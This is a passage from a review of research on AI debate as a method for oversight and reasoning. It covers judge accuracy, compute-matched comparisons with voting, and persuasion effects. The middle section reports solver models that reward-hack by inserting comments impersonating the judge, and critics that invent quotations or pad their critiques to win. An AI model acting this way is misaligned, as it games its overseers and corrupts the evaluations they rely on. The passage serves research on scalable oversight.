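The changes for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each reflect a net change of about a dozen verdicts in about 200 debates, so neither is strong evidence of how that model would judge other debates. The drop for Gemma, a small open model, is too large to dismiss. Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, dropping from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it may have trouble resisting persuasive text from a stronger model, whether or not another model argues back.

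Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the relevant facts from training, so arguments for the true answer could help them little, while arguments for the false one could mislead them. The human judges knew much less. This explanation also fits the hidden-story experiments, where the judge could not have known the answer in advance.

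The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, because it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the assigned belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. For Sonnet 4, then, debate mostly reinforced the assigned belief. The instructions also told judges to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so these results may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions as much as how it weighs evidence.

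A judge's general ability also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and found that more capable judges did better. But Elasky and colleagues note that the same work found oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Ability is not the only factor, since Rahman and colleagues got higher accuracy from model judges given personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs (78.5%) than from the same kind of judge without a persona (69.8%).

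### Using the judge's verdict as a reward

The experiments so far concern single verdicts, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because a model that learns from the judge's verdicts can learn to exploit those mistakes (reward hacking).

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right, and its verdicts supplied the reward. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. This setup is close to the trained open consultancy that Roger recommended, since the solver chooses its own answer and learns to convince the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received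 a reward of 1 − r when the solver received r.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and then held steady. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

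The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop the baseline training at the right moment. Extra text is unlikely to explain the result. The critiques had limits of 50 to 150 words, and when the researchers instead showed the judge two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline.

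But the critic can exploit the judge. The judge favoured long answers, so without a word limit the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think this happens by default in debate training unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar problem in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

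When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations and claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply then helped the judge stay accurate. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals didn't help, but their critic had not been trained in a way that rewarded bluffing. Rebuttals may help only once the critic has learned to make false accusations.

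In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that needs fewer resources. They sampled 50 solutions to each question from a proposer and 50 critiques of each solution from a critic, then favoured the solutions that a judge model scored highest. Stronger selection imitates training against the judge more closely. On programming questions, when the judge scored solutions without seeing critiques, selection made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding the critic removed this effect.

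The group also tested whether the proposer would have done as well with more time to think, by giving it as many extra tokens as the longest exchange of critique and rebuttal had used. Debate still did better on programming questions and grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal mathematical proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and this control matches the amount of computation but not what the judge reads.

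Arcadia Alignment found almost no benefit from optimising the critic as well as the proposer. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The difference may come from how much pressure was put on the judge. Picking the best of 20 solutions can only find weaknesses that the proposer already exploits occasionally, but over a long training run the proposer can learn new ways to get past a critic that never changes.

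A more basic threat to debate is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest agent builds a case whose error its honest opponent can't find efficiently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers debate among the most promising ways to oversee highly capable systems, but it also calls for a set of questions on which obfuscated arguments would succeed. Holland and colleagues describe a theoretical version of debate that lets an honest agent win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided certain stability assumptions hold. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, thinks oversight experiments have so far been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so not finding them is little reassurance.

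## Does debate beat the same computation spent without debate?

Peer debates usually beat a single agent, but they use several times as much computation. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine responses, so a fair comparison would sample nine independent answers from the same model and take the most common one, as in self-consistency. In comparisons like this, peer debate has shown little or no advantage on questions with short, definite answers. Its better results come mostly from other tasks, such as finding mistakes and avoiding harmful replies, and from protocols in which agents do more than exchange answers.

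### What counts as the same computation?

The simplest way to match budgets is to count responses, but responses differ in length. Researchers can instead match the number of tokens the agents write, or the total they write and read. The choice matters because every debater reads the others' responses from the second round on.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), three agents debating for three rounds wrote 1.06 times as many tokens as nine independent samples, but the total including tokens read was 3.4 times as high. The debates took only 1.6 times as long, since a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. With the same total number of tokens, independent sampling could have produced about 30 samples instead of nine.

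The same computation can also be used to let a single agent reason for longer. *PACE* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tran and Kiela gave debates and single agents the same number of thinking tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. With 100 tokens, debate scored 7.7 percentage points higher, but neither had enough tokens to finish reasoning. The single agent led by 1.2 points with 500 tokens, and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

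### Twenty-three models against nine samples

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. They chose mostly small models because debate has little to improve when a frontier model already answers nearly everything correctly. Each debate had three copies of one model and three rounds, followed by a vote. The single agent could also double-check its answer.

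The table shows average accuracy across the 23 models. MMLU has academic questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
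| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate scored 3.3 points higher than a single agent on GSM8K, 6.6 higher on MMLU and 5.7 higher on CommonsenseQA. It had no clear advantage over nine samples on any task, and on CommonsenseQA it scored 2.3 points lower than they did (p = .011).

Four small models account for more than half of debate's gain over one agent on MMLU. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 17% alone, worse than guessing, and 49% in debate. Ferreira and colleagues counted a question as wrong if they could not find an answer in any response, so part of the gain may come from giving an unreliable model more chances to state one. With nine samples, which give it the same chances, this model scored 45%.

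Most of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. For ten teams that each combined three different models, a vote on the first answers was 84.6% accurate. Accuracy rose to 87.2% after one exchange and stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over the next three rounds. Across the experiments, agents changed wrong answers to right ones during debate in 7.6% of agent–problem pairs and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%. Debate can improve on a vote over three first answers and still be no better than a vote over nine samples, because the extra samples also improve accuracy.

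Technical faults nearly changed these conclusions, in both directions. Some models write tens of thousands of tokens while reasoning, and their debate transcripts exceeded the software's text limit. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Across 276 comparisons, debate initially trailed sampling by 1.84 points. After Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a higher limit, the gap was 0.06 points.

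On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, debate at first led a vote among independent samples by 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The software had wrongly limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens. Independent samples often ran out before reaching an answer, while debaters in later rounds could start from their peers' answers and finish sooner. With the full allowance of 40,960 tokens, the lead disappeared, and debate matched the vote while writing about 40% fewer tokens. Counting only written tokens would therefore favour debate here, but its agents also had to read prompts of over 100,000 tokens in the third round.

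The MMLU-Pro figures may still contain faults of this kind. One model fell from 78% alone to 53% in debate, and another fell from 72% to 61% with nine samples. Missing or cut-off answers seem a more likely explanation for drops this large than a loss of reasoning ability, so the two-point lead for sampling on that task is weak evidence.

### Why exchanging answers might not help on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a theoretical reason for results like these in *Debate or Vote*. In their experiments, five agents answered questions from seven question sets, and a vote on their first answers usually did as well as further debate. The vote averaged 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and 72.4% with Llama3.1-8B, compared with 73.8% and 69.9% for the best form of debate. Debate averaged lower with both models even though it used at least three times as many responses as the vote, which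 used five.

The result for Qwen depends almost entirely on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate method 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the best debate method 73.4%. Another test with three GPT-4 agents on four sets found gaps of at most one point after one round of debate.

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent chooses each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After reading the group's answers, including its own, the agent adds one unit of weight to each answer for every agent that gave it.

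Take the puzzle of the rolling circle, where the right answer is 4 and the tempting one is 3. Suppose three identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each then has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After the exchange, the total weight is 8, and the agents' new belief depends on how many of them were right:

| Agents answering correctly | Chance of this | New belief in the right answer |
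|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75.0% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their chances, is again 60%. The exchange makes the agents more confident in some cases and less in others, but the changes cancel out. This holds for any starting belief p, total weight A and number of agents n, because on average np of the agents answer correctly:

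expected new belief = (Ap + np)/(A + n) = p

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, which means its expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is one example.

A vote among independent agents, by contrast, amplifies whichever answer is more likely. In this example, a vote on the three first answers would be right 64.8% of the time, and a vote over nine independent samples 73.3%. If the three agents instead debated for three rounds and then voted, they would also write nine responses but be right only 63.9% of the time. Since all three update on the same answers, a chance error early on affects all of them, and their later mistakes no longer cancel out.

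Amplification can also lower accuracy. If each sample had a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote over nine samples would be right 27% of the time. Taking more samples therefore helps when the model's most common answer is correct, but makes the vote more likely to be wrong when that answer is a mistake.

### What the martingale argument leaves out

The model assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments behind them, so a wrong answer carries as much weight as a right one, even if its reasoning contains an obvious error. The conclusion follows largely from this assumption, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from real debates. It does show that debate can improve answers only if good reasoning persuades agents more often than bad reasoning does.

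The result for an individual agent also requires that the agents it reads have the same belief as it does, on average. Identical agents who all read each other meet this condition. It can fail if each agent reads only some of the others, or if the agents start with different beliefs. But if agents with different beliefs all read each other and have equal total weight, the group's combined belief still doesn't change on average. So if agents only count answers, giving them different views is not enough to make the argument fail.

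Choi and colleagues describe their agents' accuracy over successive rounds as essentially flat. That is accurate for several question sets, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth, and Llama's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first and second rounds. These figures also appear to start after the first exchange, so they may leave out the largest change. A single Qwen agent solved 81% of the arithmetic problems, while the debating agents averaged 54% in the first round. If the first-round figures do follow an exchange, that exchange lowered accuracy considerably, which a neutral model also does not predict.

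How a program reads the answers can decide whether debate or voting wins. When Choi and colleagues told agents to state their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on GSM8K and debate scored 88.7%. When they used an answer-reading method from earlier work, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. Some early reports of gains from debate may therefore reflect answers that were easier for a program to find.

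Choi and colleagues also changed the rules so that agents no longer updated neutrally. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised average accuracy with Qwen to over 82%, well above the vote, but it requires someone to know the right answer already. They also tested two practical versions, one in which agents kept an answer that matched the majority and another in which they sometimes adopted the majority's answer. Both averaged about 76% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the original vote.

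There is evidence that agents can judge reasoning to some extent. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer and matched the arguments in length. They then showed the arguments to two small models as messages from a peer. For both models, on both question sets, the correct arguments left the model more favourable to the right answer than the incorrect ones did, which would not be expected if the models only counted answers.

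### Recovering an answer that the vote misses

Debate has most to offer when at least one agent finds the right answer but the majority is wrong. In the circle puzzle, this happens if the first answers are 3, 3 and 4. Zhao and colleagues call the share of such cases recoverable headroom, and divide debate's gain over a vote on the first answers into three parts:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

H is the share of questions in the recoverable headroom, and R is the share of those that debate gets right. M is the share of questions where no agent's first answer is right, and I is the share of those that debate gets right. V is the share of questions that the vote gets right, and L is the share of those that debate changes to a wrong answer.

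Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, a minority of agents has the right answer on 12%, and no agent has it on 18%. If debate recovers half of the 12% and solves a ninth of the 18%, it gains 8 points. If it also changes 5% of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, it loses 3.5 points, for a net gain of 4.5. If it changes 12% of them, it loses 8.4 points and ends up 0.4 points worse than the vote. Debate has less room to help when the vote is usually right, because most of the answers it could change are already correct.

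Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary debate among four agents with a vote over 20 samples on eight sets of questions. Debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B; with OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. But most of Qwen's gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, debate's lead with Qwen is 0.8 points. When the researchers repeated the debates five times on the same 60 questions, Qwen averaged 67.7%, so the score is sensitive to the details of the run. They did not repeat the vote, so the size of debate's advantage on those questions is hard to judge.

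They also checked whether their system's final vote, in which a judge settles ties, could explain the improvement. Across four kinds of team and five sets of questions, applying this vote to the first answers raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%. Applying it after two or three rounds of debate gave 78.3% and 78.5%. The rounds therefore improved accuracy somewhat, but they also used more computation, and using that computation to draw new samples might have helped as much.

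Debate did not always improve accuracy when an agent in the group already had the right answer. On a set of competition maths problems, debate lowered the OLMo teams' accuracy even though they had 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom.

### Larger budgets

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, report results more favourable to debate on exam questions. They gave 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3.1 70B and matched methods by estimated running time, which penalises debate less for the text its agents read. Single answers were correct 64.3% of the time. Voting over ten samples raised accuracy to 68.7%, and having four agents debate for two rounds raised it to 70.0%.

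The 1.3-point lead is small compared with the uncertainty on each score, which is about three points either way. All the methods answered the same questions, so the difference is probably more certain than those margins suggest, but Wunderlich and colleagues do not report a test of the difference. They also picked each method's best result from the settings they tried on those same questions. Debate had more chances to get a lucky result because it has two settings to vary, the number of agents and the number of rounds, while sampling has only the number of samples.

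A method called mixture-of-agents did better than either, with 71.4%. Several copies of a model answer the question, then each copy in the next layer reads all those answers, but not the earlier history, and writes a combined one. After a few layers, a final copy produces the answer. None of the copies has a position to defend, so the best evidence in this experiment that interaction helps comes from combining drafts rather than arguing over them.

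Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the budget is at most three times the computation needed for a single answer. In their experiments, voting stopped improving at about ten samples and debate at about four agents, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. Debate always did best with two rounds, which fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that the first exchange matters most. The experiments did not include models trained to reason at length, which may gain less from reading other agents' drafts because they can check and revise their own work before answering.

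### Finding mistakes

Voting is less suited to tasks where different models notice different things. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different models to decide whether another model's response contained a mistake. The responses included maths problems written to a specification and checks of factual claims against evidence. A judge that always sided with whichever of the pair was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

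Two common kinds of debate failed to do this. When the agents had to defend opposite verdicts, they misrepresented the requirements and made overconfident claims, and the judge missed many real mistakes. Four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than their stronger model did alone. When the agents sought consensus, a strong agent often gave up a correct verdict to agree with a weaker agent.

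Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute both failures to the agents' goals. An agent whose only goal is to win has no reason to send truthful messages, so in the worst case a sensible judge learns nothing from the debate. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which opposing debaters helped a judge by quoting a story the judge couldn't see. An agent whose only goal is agreement will tend to drop the objections the judge most needs to hear.

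In their alternative, collaborative debate, agents are told to add missing evidence, accept correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program also checks that their quotations match the source exactly. This was the only protocol with a higher average score than the stronger single model, and Chen, Niu and colleagues report that it also beat self-consistency and voting with the same token budget.

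The result shows that a comparison using one protocol can't answer the question for all of them. But the improvement may not come from the exchange alone, because checking quotations gives the judge reliable information that ordinary sampling doesn't, and a single agent could use the same check. The scoring measure, F2, also gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. If half the responses contained mistakes, a judge that flagged every response would get an F2 of 0.83 out of 1. Some of the difference between protocols could therefore come from how readily the judge reports a mistake.

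### Avoiding harmful answers

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate makes models less likely to comply with harmful requests. Three small models answered each request and then discussed the safety of their answers over three rounds. In one version, another agent questioned the debaters about their assumptions. A safety classifier marked every response as safe or unsafe.

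Asad and colleagues compared debate with self-revision and with self-critique, in which an agent revises its answer according to human-written safety rules. They also gave some debaters a memory of lessons from earlier unsafe answers. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, for two groups of three models.

| Procedure | First group | Second group |
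|---|---|---|
| Answer once | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Peer debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Debate with a questioner and written memory | 15.2% | 6.4% |

Debate beat self-revision over the same number of rounds, especially when the debate included a questioner. The questioner was GPT-4o-mini, which is more capable than the debaters and has strong safety training, but Asad and colleagues found that a weaker open model also helped in that role.

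Self-critique did better than debate without memory on these requests. But on CoSafe, a set of less direct requests made in conversation, 8.1% and 11.2% of self-critique's responses were unsafe, compared with 4.5% and 5.8% for debate with a questioner. The written rules may work better for obviously harmful requests than for ones whose harm depends on the conversation.

Debaters wrote more per turn, so Asad and colleagues gave self-critique extra revisions until it had written about as many tokens. It still did not match debate's safety gains. For some models it stopped improving or got worse, and Qwen3-8B needed up to nine revisions to approach the result of a three-round debate. However, the debaters had memory in the round-by-round comparison. In the table, self-critique is close to debate with written memory, and debate without that memory did much worse, so the remembered lessons from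 past failures may explain more of the advantage than the exchange of arguments.

The comparison with independent samples is also less decisive than it looks, because drawing more samples can't be expected to change their average safety. It helps only if something then chooses among them. In the second group, an average of 42.8% of responses were unsafe with three samples per model and 42.7% with five, against 28.9% for debate with a questioner. But all five samples were unsafe in only 29.7% of cases, so a system that used the safety classifier to pick a response could have come close to debate.

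One form of memory reduced unsafe responses further, to 3.6% and 0.2%. It turned past failures into rules that blocked similar requests before any agent answered. Those figures are evidence for filtering requests and have little bearing on debate.

### Choosing between attempts

The benefit agents can get from interacting depends on whether there is already a good way to choose between their attempts. On multiple-choice questions, voting takes little computation and works whenever the right answer is the most common one. To improve on the vote, agents who read each other's work mainly have to recover right answers held by a minority, and they risk losing some held by the majority. Simply exchanging answers helps them little with this. Proofs, programs and long replies rarely match word for word, so voting on them requires some other way to compare them.

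Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied 12 long tasks on which a program could score every attempt, including writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 agents each working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. The small teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to collaboration raising the average quality of an attempt and separate teams producing varied attempts for the program to choose from. The agents collaborated rather than arguing for opposing answers, so the result supports interaction in general rather than debate specifically.

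The knee system has no program that can score its reports and no simple vote. Its specialists also receive different data, so repeated answers from one would not draw on the other's data. A fair comparison would be a single agent that receives both sets of data, writes as many reports as the team does, and then combines them.

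## Do agents change their answers because of what the others say?

Agents often change their answers during a debate, but many would have done so if simply asked to think again. Messages from other agents do cause further changes. On questions with definite answers, these changes go both toward and away from the correct answer, and they have usually made the group's vote little or no more accurate.

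### Reconsidering alone

Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. They then took 1,040 questions on which the five had disagreed and asked every agent each one again under three conditions. In every condition, they showed the agent the question, the options and its own first answer, but not the reasoning behind it, and asked it to reconsider.

| What the agent saw of the others | Agents that changed their answer | Accuracy of individual answers |
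|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Their answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

The agents' first answers to these questions were 36.9% accurate. Half of them changed in the full debate, but more than a third changed even when the agents had nothing new to read.

Hao and colleagues estimated peer influence from the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer when it saw the others' answers. In another 487, it switched only when it could also read their reasoning. These are rough estimates, because in each case the agent reconsidered alone only once. Some agents that kept their answer might have changed it on a second attempt alone, and some that changed alone might also have followed their peers.

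The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A self-revision control therefore has to use the same wording as the debate, or part of the measured difference between the two will come from the prompt.

Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing the other copies' answers seems to have made Qwen3-Plus less likely to change its own, as it then changed only 47.8%. Subtracting the rate alone from the rate with peers would give a negative estimate of peer influence for this model, even though some of its agents kept their answer when alone and changed it after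 seeing the others'.

### Why better individual answers may not improve the vote

On the disputed questions, individual answers were 3.7 points more accurate after full debate than after self-revision. But over all 4,900 questions, the group's vote was equally accurate after either method, at 77.35%, up from 76.22% for a vote on the first answers. Debate used 57% more tokens than self-revision, 7,019 per question compared with 4,469.

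A vote depends only on which answer has the most support, so many individual changes don't affect it. Suppose five agents answer two questions, and three of them are right on each. After discussion, both wrong agents switch to the right answer on the first question. On the second, one right agent switches to the answer that the two wrong agents share. Seven of the ten individual answers are now right, up from six, but the group's vote is right on only one question instead of both.

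With GPT-4o, debate made 107 wrong votes right and 107 right votes wrong, compared with self-revision. The exact tie is partly luck. Hao and colleagues put the uncertainty in the net effect at 0.59 percentage points either way across all questions, but only the votes on the 1,040 disputed questions could change. On those alone, the same uncertainty is about 2.8 points, so debate could still have modestly helped or hurt accuracy there.

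An agent can copy a right answer only if a peer has it. Among the agents that gave a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. In another experiment, the researchers chose the four peers' answers and varied how many were correct. Every agent started out wrong. The share that ended up right was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

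This limits how well debate can recover the right answer when the majority is wrong. Agents also often gave up a right answer that no other agent shared. In 98 cases, only one agent had the right answer, and it kept that answer when it reconsidered by itself. It adopted a wrong answer in 68.4% of these cases after seeing the others' answers, and in 95.9% when it could also read their reasoning.

After adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. In full debate, 40.4% of wrong agents with a correct peer switched to the right answer, while 32.1% of right agents switched to a wrong one. The gap was just as large when agents saw only their peers' answers (33.1% against 24.4%), so seeing the reasoning as well made agents more likely to switch but no better at choosing when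 to.

### Replacing the arguments with unrelated reasoning

An unrelated-message control gives agents extra text, as a debate does, but the text is irrelevant to the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared this control with debate and self-revision in three-round experiments with teams of ten agents. In the control, each agent received reasoning that its peers had written about other problems from the same set. GSM-Hard contains school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions from five difficult subjects, such as college physics and formal logic.

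| Model and task | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

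Debate scored below self-revision in every row, although the differences for Llama were not significant.

The first column gives the accuracy of one agent's answer, while the other columns give the accuracy of a vote among ten. Qwen's rise from 25.6% to 58.8% on GSM-Hard with debate therefore combines the effects of voting and revising. According to the paper, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer in the first round on only 39.7% of problems, so a vote on the first answers could not have scored higher. Revision must therefore account for at least 19 of the 33 points gained with debate and at least 21 of the 35 gained with self-revision.

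The agents' first answers may have been so poor because the first prompt asked for at most four lines of work. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let a single agent write more and told it to check its calculations, it scored 43.5%.

Qwen's agents gained no more from their peers' reasoning about the same maths problem than from reasoning about a different one. This doesn't show that irrelevant text makes a model better at maths. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated messages were coherent solutions to other problems, so agents may have picked up a useful arithmetic routine or a clearer way to set out their work. They recommend random tokens or shuffled sentences as a stricter control.

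Filler or irrelevant text seems to have little effect in most cases. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it changed a single agent's accuracy by at most 6 points in all but one case. A false passage relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points.

A harmless unrelated message would be harder to find for a medical team. If the Structuralist in the knee system received a report about another patient, it might apply the believable risks and pain scores in that report to the wrong knee. The control would then measure confusion between patients as well as the effect of extra text.

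The comparison was also a limited test of argument because the program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens to keep prompts short, so debaters may not have seen a key step. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the Qwen experiment with a setting that makes answers more varied, self-revision lost its six-point lead on MMLU-Hard. Debate scored 61.7% and self-revision 60.0%, a difference that was not significant.

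### When debate breaks more answers than it repairs

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard was the worst of all. The model scored 20.7% with debate, lower than with a single answer, and 48.3% with self-revision. Debating agents gave up a right answer 70.0% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 10.7% of the time. In 56 of the 100 attempts where self-revision succeeded and debate failed, most of the debaters had started with the right answer.

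On MMLU-Hard, a limit of 350 tokens per reply caused most of the same model's apparent collapse. Under that limit, 82.2% of the debaters' final replies stopped before they reached an answer, and debate trailed self-revision by 26.3 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the gap to 3.3 points. Missing answers can't explain the collapse on maths, where fewer than 1% of replies lacked one.

Repair and break rates are easy to misread because they are percentages of different groups. The repair rate is a share of the wrong answers, and the break rate is a share of the right ones. If a share p of agents is right, repairs and breaks cancel out when:

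(1 − p) × repair rate = p × break rate

Solving for p gives the accuracy at which the agents stop improving:

p = repair rate / (repair rate + break rate)

For Ministral on GSM-Hard, this is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.700), or about 13%. The individual agents finished at 14.4%, so debate had brought them down almost to that level.

The formula also implies that there was hardly any individual gain for the vote to lose by the time Qwen's agents finished on MMLU-Hard. Their repair rate was 18.9% and their break rate 12.9%. At these rates, repairs and breaks balance at 59% accuracy, and the agents finished at 59.9%. Bertalanič and Fortuna instead interpret the rates as evidence that the exchange helped individual agents and that the vote then lost the gain.

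### Do agents follow the answer or the argument?

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked at the moment when an agent changes its mind. They compared debates among three copies of a small open model with self-revision over the same number of rounds. In both conditions, they took agents that had changed their answer, went back to the point before the agent had written any new reasoning, and made it answer at once.

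For Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65.4% of the changes made in debate and 22.3% of those made in self-revision. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. Many debaters therefore seem to have settled on a new answer as soon as they read their peers' messages. The reasoning they wrote afterwards may explain the change without having caused it, so a transcript is a poor guide to why an agent changed its answer.

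Batra and colleagues tested whether adding filler text between reading and answering would change this result. Repeating a neutral sentence up to the length of the agent's own reasoning made little difference. Inserting reasoning that the model had written about another question cut the gap between debate and self-revision from 43.0 points to 4.6, so other text could displace the early preference, even though that preference was real.

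An agent can decide quickly and still respond to an argument. In another test, the researchers removed either the reasoning or the final answer from the peers' messages. The odds that Qwen would choose the peer's answer over its own rose by a factor of about 1.8 when only the final answer was left, and about 3.7 when only the reasoning was left. The test can't fully separate the influence of the reasoning from that of the answer, because reasoning often makes its conclusion obvious even without the last line.

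Zhao and colleagues found correct arguments more persuasive than incorrect ones, but a plausible wrong argument can still be very persuasive. Hao and colleagues told agents that their previous answer was correct, then showed them a single peer that supported a wrong answer in one of four ways. The table shows how often the agents adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
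|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The generic text consisted of remarks like saying that the answer suited the overall context of the question. It made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. Specific but faulty reasoning persuaded all three models most, though it was also about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. The models accepted wrong answers much more often than one should expect in an ordinary debate, because the researchers picked cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. In nearly half of those cases, the correct "previous answer" was not the one GPT-4o had actually given.

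Part of the problem may be that agents in an ordinary debate don't have to address what their peers wrote. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) reports that targeted advice made agents' replies more specific to their peers' arguments, as rated by a language model.

### How much does agreement after a debate prove?

Three specialists who reach the same diagnosis separately give a patient good reason to trust it. If two of them simply followed the first, their agreement adds much less. Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence with the formula:

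effective number of voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

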